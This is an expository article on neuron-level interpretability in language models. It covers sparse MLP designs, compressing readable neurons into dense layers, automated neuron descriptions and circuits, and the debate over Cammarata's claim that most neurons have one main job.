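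A further experiment tested whether the choice of neurons carries facts, using associations from the stories such as "The turtle was slow". Schug ran the model on "The turtle was" but replaced the gating weights at some positions with those from a prompt about a different noun. Let m be the logit of "slow" minus the logit of the other noun's adjective. He measured the effect as

(m after the replacement − m for the turtle) / (m for the other noun − m for the turtle)

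If m is 3 for the turtle and −3 for the other noun, a replacement that lowers m from 3 to 1 has an effect of one third. An effect of 1 would mean the gating weights fully determine the answer.

The effects were moderate. They were larger when Schug replaced the weights at the noun than at "was", so the model seems to retrieve the association as soon as it processes the noun. Replacing the weights in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but replacing them in all four had a much larger one. The choice of neurons in several layers thus carries part of the association, though the result doesn't identify a neuron for slowness or for turtles.

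### Eight active neurons per token

*Sparse Transformer*, which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina published in October 2026, comes closest to SoLU's original aim. Its MLP layers use ReLU and then set all but the K largest activations to zero:

MLP(x) = W_out TopK(ReLU(W_in x))

SoLU encourages sparsity, but LayerNorm could restore the small activations that SoLU had suppressed. This function enforces sparsity with TopK. The output weights multiply exactly the values that researchers look at, so an activation that TopK removes can't affect the layer's output.

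The group trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, with different widths and values of K. The stream had 256 dimensions, and they measured width by the number M of neurons per dimension. They summarized the loss with the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. Making the layer 2.3 times as wide compensates for this. The model that the group chose to study has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight are active on each token, but an ordinary ReLU model reached the same loss with only 1,024. The extra neurons require more computation, because a layer has to calculate all 8,192 inputs before it can find the eight largest.

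To measure readability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the texts that activated it most strongly. They then gave GPT-4o-mini 20 new texts for each neuron, ten of which activated it, and had it use the description to predict which ones.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
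| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 56.5% |
| Guessing | | 50% |

Width alone helps a little, but most of the gain comes from sparsity. This evidence is stronger than the SoLU test's because the neurons were chosen at random and the descriptions had to predict their activity on new texts, including texts where the neuron was inactive. Still, most of the texts that activated a neuron did so strongly, and it may be easier to recognize when a neuron is inactive if it fires on only one token in a thousand.

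The result also seems to conflict with Bricken and colleagues' finding that neurons remained hard to interpret even when only one could fire at a time. Their explanation, that neurons with several meanings lower the cross-entropy loss, applies when features outnumber neurons. Children's stories contain so few ideas that 8,192 neurons per layer may be almost enough, but it is unclear whether this is also true of ordinary text.

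The group also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each. Some are concept neurons, including one in the first layer that fires on planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm" and one in the last layer that fires on loud noises. Many others respond to a token in a particular context, like the SoLU neurons for "die". One fires on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and another fires on "listen" when a character isn't listening.

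The examples include weaker activations. A neuron that fires most strongly on "lesson" at the end of a story also fires at a tenth of that strength on "that" after "learned", which fits the same idea. Another neuron fires on the colon or dash before a story reveals something surprising, but its weak examples include "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", which doesn't obviously fit. So even here, a clear description of a neuron's strongest examples sometimes doesn't fit the weaker ones.

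### From "hungry" to "eat"

The sparse model also shows token neurons and concept neurons working together. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigns "eat" a probability of 98 percent. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and looked for a small set that could reproduce it with all other neurons switched off. Eleven neurons were enough to produce 95 percent of the original probability. Switching off just those eleven reduced it to a fifth, while switching off eleven random neurons had almost no effect.

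In the first layer, some of these neurons fire on the tokens "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent a hungry character or the presence of a named character. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and finally "eat". Elhage and colleagues described a similar pattern in SoLU models, although here no word needs to be assembled from fragments.

When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its usual activation, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" became more likely. That supports their interpretation, but a ReLU neuron's activation can never be negative, so the test puts the model in a state that no text could produce.

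They repeated the search on 15 other prompts and found a sufficient set of at most 50 neurons for 14 of them. The median set size over all the successful cases was 12. Some sets were sufficient but not necessary. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but without them the model still gave "mirror" about 90 percent of its original probability, so other parts of the network can evidently support the same prediction.

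### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Because this model's neurons are mostly readable, the researchers could use them to test a central claim of the superposition hypothesis, that polysemantic neurons result from compressing a large sparse network into a smaller dense one. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the model's third MLP layer from the same inputs. The smaller layer copied the larger one fairly well, with a normalized error of about 8 percent.

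To compare the layers, the researchers averaged the activation of each dense neuron over the tokens on which a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of a typical dense neuron's activity.

One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that had nothing obvious in common. They fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promote body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time. Someone who saw only the dense neuron would probably call it polysemantic, but here we know which meanings went into it.

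The figure of 150 follows almost entirely from the figure of 20. If 8,192 sparse neurons each use 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron is used by 160 sparse neurons on average. The figure of 20 is more informative because it suggests that the small layer keeps each feature fairly concentrated, in about 20 dense neurons instead of hundreds.

The weights provide more direct evidence. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons, giving more influence to those that contributed more to its activity. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Dense neurons are therefore mixtures of readable ones to a considerable extent.

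The group also found that sparse neurons that often fire together share more of the same dense neurons. This would be surprising if networks mainly combine features that rarely occur together, as Gurnee and colleagues argued for word pairs. But the measurement makes this result likely anyway, because the researchers average the dense activations over the tokens on which each sparse neuron fires. Two sparse neurons that fire on the same tokens will therefore have similar averages.

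The experiment shows that compression can turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones in a model of real sentences, but not that ordinary language models contain a compressed version of a layer with readable neurons. Ordinary models aren't trained to imitate a sparse network, and their training minimizes cross-entropy instead of the squared error used in the experiment.

They also used the sparse layer to check whether learned features recover the units a model uses. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the closest neuron's output weights. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and as many active at once, so it could have represented the neurons exactly, but it didn't learn to do so. If the neurons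 are the right units in this model, readable autoencoder features may often not be the units a model computes with.

### Cost, size and use in large models

| Design | Cost | Largest model trained | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | 6% less data-efficient than SwiGLU, about equal in training time | 335 million parameters, or 1.1 billion by conversion | Eigenvectors in image models, one hand-picked language circuit, correlations with autoencoder features |
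| Signed Quadratic Shrink | None visible in very small models | Four layers with a 128-dimensional stream | Eigenvectors in image models only |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuit sizes on 20 tasks, a few circuits studied by hand |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons | None at equal computation, with training time not compared | 4 billion parameters | Clusters and replaced gating weights in a four-layer model |
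| Sparse Transformer | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss | Five layers, with about 42 million MLP weights | Automated scores for 100 random neurons, circuits for 16 prompts |

No frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is publicly known to use one of these designs. Schug observes that changes made for interpretability struggle to be adopted because they usually reduce performance or are difficult to scale. This explains the case of weight-sparse transformers well, but bilinear layers less well, because their measured performance loss is small. Still, developers have little reason to accept even a small loss for a benefit that researchers have demonstrated mainly on digits and children's stories. Elhage and colleagues tested SoLU's neurons in a model with 50 billion parameters, but nobody has examined the neurons of a later design in a model near that size.

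## The return to single neurons, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who want to understand today's most capable models have to work with ordinary neurons or with units they extract from them. From 2024 on, several groups returned to the neurons themselves, with better tools for describing them than OpenAI had in 2023 and less confidence in sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, went further and argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main job.

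### Doubts about autoencoder features

By 2024, many researchers had switched from neurons to autoencoder features, but the results soon disappointed them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different results. Many features were also vaguer than they had seemed. A feature for "God", for example, might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

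None of this shows that neurons are better than features, since a vague neuron is as hard to use as a vague feature. But neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network to find them or decide how many there should be. Using them also introduces no reconstruction error, because the MLP's output weights multiply their activations directly.

Some researchers also came to think that different parts of a model need different tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, said he expected the residual stream and attention to need new methods, but considered MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable.

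### Better descriptions, and circuits made of neurons

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, improved on OpenAI's automatic neuron descriptions in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Its researchers trained one model to write several candidate descriptions from a neuron's top-activating examples and another to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, then kept the candidate that gave the most accurate predictions. They described the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B this way, treating positive and negative activations separately, and reported that the descriptions were about as good as those written by human experts.

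This means that poor descriptions from 2023 are weak evidence that the neurons themselves are uninterpretable. A neuron's weaker activations are no easier to explain than before, though, because the descriptions still come from its strongest ones.

Transluce later studied how many neurons a model needs for a particular task in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025). The researchers used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution. In the simplest version, if a neuron's activation is 2 and raising it by 1 would raise the correct answer's logit by about 0.3, its estimated contribution is 0.6. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions and tested whether these controlled the answer.

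In one study, about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. The researchers concluded that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

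That removes one reason for preferring autoencoders, but a short list of neurons for one task doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron in the agreement circuit could do something unrelated in other texts.

### Groups of neurons

A compromise is to look for groups of neurons that fire together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva did this in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025). Let A be a table of activations with one row per neuron and one column per token. The method approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

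A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each column of Z describes a group by giving every neuron a weight, which can be negative. Y records how strongly each group is present at each token. For example, a group for days might have weights (2, 1, 0) on three neurons, and a group for music might have weights (0, 1, −1).

| | "Monday" | "Friday" | "violin" | "Sunday concert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
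| Days group | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Music group | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Neuron 2 fires on all four texts and looks polysemantic, but the two groups separate its meanings. The method has to find both groups using only the bottom three rows.

Shafran and colleagues tested this method of grouping neurons on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The groups steered the models' output better than autoencoder features or directions computed from labeled examples. Groups with related meanings often shared some of their neurons. This supports analyzing the layer in terms of its neurons without requiring each neuron to have a single meaning. As with autoencoders, though, the researcher chooses how many groups to look for.

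### The cat and car neuron

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he had co-written the 2020 article "Zoom In", which treated neurons as the building blocks of image models, and had started OpenAI's automated interpretability project in 2023. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he called the essay a working hypothesis and separated his observations from his more speculative expectations.

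His first example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image model that Google built in 2014. "Zoom In" had presented it as a clear case of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, because it fires on cats and cars. Cammarata now argues that the common element is a V shape, since a cat's face and the front of a car seen from an angle both come to a point. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He says he noticed the shared shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

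Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions a dobermann's face and a snail's shell as examples that don't activate the neuron. If the neuron represented animal faces, the dobermann's face should activate it.

This appears to be the neuron that Elhage and colleagues used as their example of polysemanticity. They couldn't rule out that the things it responds to have something in common, and Cammarata seems to have found a shared V shape, at least in the faces and cars. Their list also included paws, which fit a V shape less obviously.

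A revision of 30 October qualified the claim. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata now says the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. He originally said it was a V-shape neuron and not a cat and car neuron. If only the shape mattered, a plain V should activate the neuron as strongly as a cat's face does. But if the neuron detects two kinds of object that share a shape, one could reasonably say it has either one meaning or two.

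Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose, regardless of whether the object in that pose is a dog or a car. He advises trying to describe a neuron without listing groups of nouns.

### How a neuron for "iy" could come to mean "do it yourself"

In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata gives several reasons why a neuron can look polysemantic. Researchers may have bad tools or use them to write bad descriptions. The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or training data. The neuron may have branched out into related meanings during training, which he calls recursive generalization. Superposition is also possible, but he thinks recursive generalization explains most of the cases that better tools and models don't resolve.

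He describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

A made-up example shows how training could produce this. The first coordinate of the residual stream represents the letters "iy", and the second represents the idea of doing something yourself. The neuron starts with input weights (1, 0). Suppose the model would predict the next token better if the neuron fired more strongly on "diy", where the stream is (1, 1). Gradient descent then adds a small multiple of (1, 1) to the input weights. If the multiple is 0.5, the weights become (1.5, 0.5).

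| Text | Stream | Input to neuron before | Input to neuron after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iy" in another word | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| "diy" | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| "do it yourself" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The neuron now responds slightly to a phrase it never fired on before. If this response helps the model, further training will strengthen it. The neuron has gone from representing a piece of spelling to representing something closer to a concept, so the distinction between token neurons and concept neurons is partly a matter of how far a neuron has developed.

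Under recursive generalization, each new meaning a neuron acquires is related to one it already had, whereas superposition allows a network to combine unrelated features, provided that they rarely occur at the same time. Recursive generalization is therefore a way for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already listed three others, including one in which the network represents features nonlinearly.

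But each meaning in the chain only has to resemble the previous one, so with enough steps one can connect almost any two concepts. The order in which the neuron learned its meanings is better evidence. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and check whether "diy" appeared before "do it yourself". They could also check whether the finished neuron still responds to the intermediate meaning.

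### The "pr" neuron

Cammarata found a neuron in what he describes as a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Base64 strings in web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the Base64 and found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

The neuron can detect "pr" in Base64 by recognizing a few short strings, so the model doesn't have to decode the text. Base64 turns every three characters into four, so the encoding of "pr" depends on where its letters fall in a group of three. For example, "pro" becomes "cHJv" and "apr" becomes "YXBy". If "pr" starts a group and a lowercase letter follows, the group's encoding always begins with "cHJ".

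The Bengali connection would be more interesting because it depends on the English translation, but it would also be easier to find by chance. If one in a hundred English words contains "pr", a translated passage of 50 words has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one such word. The evidence is strong only if the neuron fires on the Bengali words whose translations contain "pr".

Someone who saw the three kinds of text without decoding them would have called this neuron polysemantic. One of the Base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found confused them in a similar way until they decoded the strings. Both units were more coherent than they looked. Although the "pr" neuron responds to a spelling in more than one form, it is still much closer to a token neuron than to a concept neuron.

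### Narrow concepts and neurons as gates

Other neurons in the essay respond to quite specific ideas. One responds to the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues like this one are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. Mowshowitz compares such neurons to German compound words. In his reading, a network uses another neuron to represent a new concept.

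A description this narrow is useful because it could easily be proven wrong. It implies that the neuron should not activate when someone merely buys something cheap, or when the bargain works well but nobody feels vindicated. Top-activating examples don't include such near misses, so researchers have to write them or search for them.

Cammarata also suggests paying more attention to what a neuron does than to what it detects. He now sees neurons as "control flow", the part of a program that determines which instructions run. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes his view that a neuron often gates a region of the network. He thinks it is better to ask what the neuron lets through and keeps out than whether it has a single meaning, which he calls "almost the wrong question".

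This fits the "an" neuron in GPT-2 and other neurons that promote one token in several unrelated contexts. But it makes the essay's main percentages harder to interpret, because they count neurons with one main job, and a job could be either the kind of input a neuron responds to or the effect it has. For example, the GPT-2 neuron that promotes "number" responds to two kinds of input but has only one effect.

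### The audits of Qwen3-32B and GPT-2 XL

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba, about 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understandable. HeadTopics notes that these figures depend on the thresholds.

A neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign its activation can take. Dividing a gated neuron this way makes sense because the two signs can have opposite effects, as with the OLMo-7B neuron for "when".

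Counting each pole separately also makes the test easier to pass. A neuron that responds to legal language on one pole and to recipes on the other counts as two clean poles, although the neuron has two functions. If 90 percent of all poles are clean, between 80 and 90 percent of neurons have two clean poles, depending on how often the unclean poles belong to the same neuron. The share of clean poles doesn't show how many of those neurons have two poles with the same function or opposite functions.

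An average over the whole model can also hide large differences between layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so the total could be 90 percent even if none of the poles in six layers were readable. Gurnee and colleagues found the most signs of superposition in early layers, so figures for each layer would be useful.

The audit of GPT-2 XL is easier to compare with earlier work. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, found one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. That figure depends far more on how he judged what counts as one main meaning than on sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way.

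Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K3 and others with up to trillions of parameters. He promised details in a companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK described the debate.

He thinks larger models are easier to study in some ways, because their neurons are narrower and each good description limits what the connected neurons could be doing, which he compares to a crossword. For the same reason, he expects that understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of smaller parts that researchers will discover only by looking. His most optimistic conclusion, which he labels highly speculative, is that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

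### Is the standard too loose?

Reactions to the essay varied widely. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Leo Gao, who had worked on weight-sparse transformers, was among the interpretability researchers who thought it was merely fine, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz considers it an important update but thinks researchers outside the field overstated it.

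Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

Much of this disagreement is about how to count a neuron's meanings. Cammarata would group two or three related meanings together. He argues that the grouping is not a problem for the network, which treats the meanings as similar, and that calling a neuron polysemantic often only means that nobody has explained it yet. That is a fair reply if someone can show that the network does treat the meanings as similar, for instance that the neuron's output is useful in the same way on "diy" and on "do it yourself".

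Without such a test, the reply is too convenient, because people are good at finding common elements. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. But Italy produces many other things, and so do other countries. The description is somewhat credible only if the neuron also fires on Italian shoes and doesn't fire on Swedish warships.

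A control experiment could show how easily auditors find a common element where there is none. Auditors would judge sets of top examples mixed from two random neurons, without being told that they were mixtures. If half of the mixtures passed as having one main job, a score of 90 percent would mean much less. The small model in *Sparse Transformer* offers an even better control, because readable neurons were compressed into a dense layer and the meanings that went into each dense neuron are roughly known.

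The dispute is also about whether to count weak activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on home repairs, 4 on recipes and 1 on court rulings. An auditor who ignores activations below half the maximum will count one topic for this neuron. A cutoff at a quarter of the maximum gives two topics, and no cutoff gives three. Huang and colleagues used no cutoff in their audit. Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its causal effect, so an audit that concentrates on strong activations could identify each neuron's main topic correctly and still miss most of what the neurons do.

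Nanda's earlier definition of a monosemantic neuron allowed for some weak activations on other features, so he probably objects to the stronger ones.

### Incomplete explanations and missing circuits

Nanda also doubts that correctly describing a neuron's main function would guarantee safety. In a deliberately absurd example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Neurons affect the output in combination, and there are far more combinations than neurons. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs.

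HeadTopics reports a related objection from Nanda, that researchers need to explain how neurons connect to form circuits. Cammarata would probably agree, since he proposes studying both the mechanisms and the data that flows between them. He argues that readable neurons make this easier. Transluce's circuits show that about a hundred neurons can control a simple behavior, which partly supports his argument. Nobody has shown the same for a behavior as complicated as deception.

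The poles that are still not understood also matter more for safety than for a general understanding of language models. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so if 2 to 4 percent are not understood, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000, easily enough to hide an important mechanism.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, stressed that the findings had not been peer reviewed. Peer review alone wouldn't settle the dispute, since reviewers would also have to decide how strict the standard should be. The companion paper could help more if it included the neurons, descriptions and thresholds, so that other researchers could apply their own standard to the same sample.

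### Five percentages that don't form a trend

The table shows what each published figure measures. The figures measure different things, so putting them in order does not show that language models, or the researchers who study them, have improved greatly.

| Figure | Units examined | Condition for passing | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 240 neurons from ordinary models, 2022 | One rule covers at least 80% of the strongest firings | Three researchers, without knowing the type of model |
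| 60% | 240 neurons from SoLU models, 2022 | The same | The same |
| 1.7% | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A description counts as good by the project's most generous measure | GPT-4 |
| 70% | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | Cammarata, with AI tools |
| 90% | Poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed | Cammarata, in preliminary audits |

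The figures of 35 and 1.7 percent both describe ordinary models from before 2024, and they differ about twentyfold because the tests differed. The 35 percent figure, from 2022, counts neurons for which a person could recognize a pattern among the strongest examples. The 1.7 percent figure, from 2023, counts neurons for which a description written by GPT-4 was good enough to predict activations.

A perfectly coherent neuron can fail the second test. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on ten tokens in a long text, all of them forms of "diy". GPT-4 describes it as responding to home improvement and predicts that it will fire on 100 tokens, including those ten. When firing is rare, the correlation between prediction and reality is approximately the number of correct predictions divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

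10 / √(10 × 100) ≈ 0.32

This neuron would look mostly unexplained in 2023 and have one main meaning in 2026, although nothing about it has changed.

The figures of 1.7 and 70 percent both come from GPT-2 XL, so none of the increase can come from better neurons. It must come from better descriptions, a more lenient question or both. To separate these, one could score the new descriptions of the 500 neurons with the 2023 procedure. An average score well above the earlier 0.15 would show that the descriptions had improved.

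Only the first two figures come from a controlled comparison, which used the same evaluators and rule for both kinds of model. The last two may use similar standards, so they could indicate that Qwen3-32B has more readable neurons than GPT-2 XL. But one counts neurons and the other counts poles. GPT-2 XL's neurons use GeLU, which never goes below about −0.17, so most of them effectively have only a positive pole. Mowshowitz also warns against treating the step from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement.

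### Abstract patterns in sets of neurons

In November 2026, however, Nordfors reported neuron maps in which most neurons contribute to several patterns, topics or languages, and only sets of neurons separate an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, from the topic of a text.

In one of Nordfors's tests, Qwen3.8-27B was given a text that compared a deadlocked legislature to a pile of grains locked together. The model correctly identified the pattern as a jamming transition and the subject as political science. After Nordfors switched off the neurons for tipping points, it still gave political science as the subject but labeled the pattern "metaphorical analogy". When he switched off the neurons for politics instead, it described the text as being about glass. Switching off at least as many random neurons did not change the answers.

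This result is cleaner than his collapsing ecosystem example, where the model also began to describe the text as nonsense. But "metaphorical analogy" correctly describes the text, so the model may have switched from its usual answer to another reasonable one without losing the concept.

The maps don't necessarily contradict Cammarata's audit. A neuron that detects only sudden collapse would fire on texts about tipping points and on many texts about ecology, so Nordfors would find it in both sets. He describes a similar neuron in layer 22, which responds mostly to tipping points and a little to topics where they are common, such as thermodynamics.

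The size of the sets also guarantees some overlap. Each contains at least 40,000 of the model's 1.1 million neurons, so at most 27 sets could exist without sharing any, and a language model has to deal with far more topics and patterns than that. Nordfors didn't publish the method behind his maps, so it is hard to judge how much of the overlap comes from the neurons themselves and how much from the choice of set size.

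He also mapped OLMo-2-7B at eight points during training. The separation between patterns and topics was visible after 51 billion tokens, sharpened until about 500 billion and then stayed the same up to 3.9 trillion. Similar maps that followed individual neurons could help test recursive generalization by showing whether a neuron's later meanings grew out of its earlier ones.

### Axes that are only partly special

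In another study from November 2026, De Varda and colleagues asked whether single coordinates are special at all, without requiring anyone to describe them. They studied 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. In their account, a coordinate can be special because it recurs in other systems or because it matches a property that people can name.

They tested both in the same way. For each target, such as a grammatical property, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of sentences, then measured that correlation on new sentences. They repeated the search after randomly rotating the coordinate system. For example, if a target perfectly matched one of two independent, equally variable coordinates, a 45-degree rotation would lower the best correlation from 1 to 0.71.

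De Varda and colleagues used brain scans of people reading sentences as one set of targets. Rotating the models' coordinates lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for all 12 models. Scores also fell for features of word formation, grammar and word meaning. But the best rotation the researchers could find did better than the models' own coordinates, so they call the coordinates "partially canonical".

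These coordinates belong to the models' hidden states and not to the MLP's hidden layer, so the study can't confirm or refute Cammarata's percentages.

De Varda and colleagues point out that a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, can still match one property better than a random combination of units would. The word-pair neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia are an example. So even if Nanda's stricter standard is right and many neurons have several meanings, studying neurons can reveal structure that a method that doesn't depend on the choice of axes would miss.
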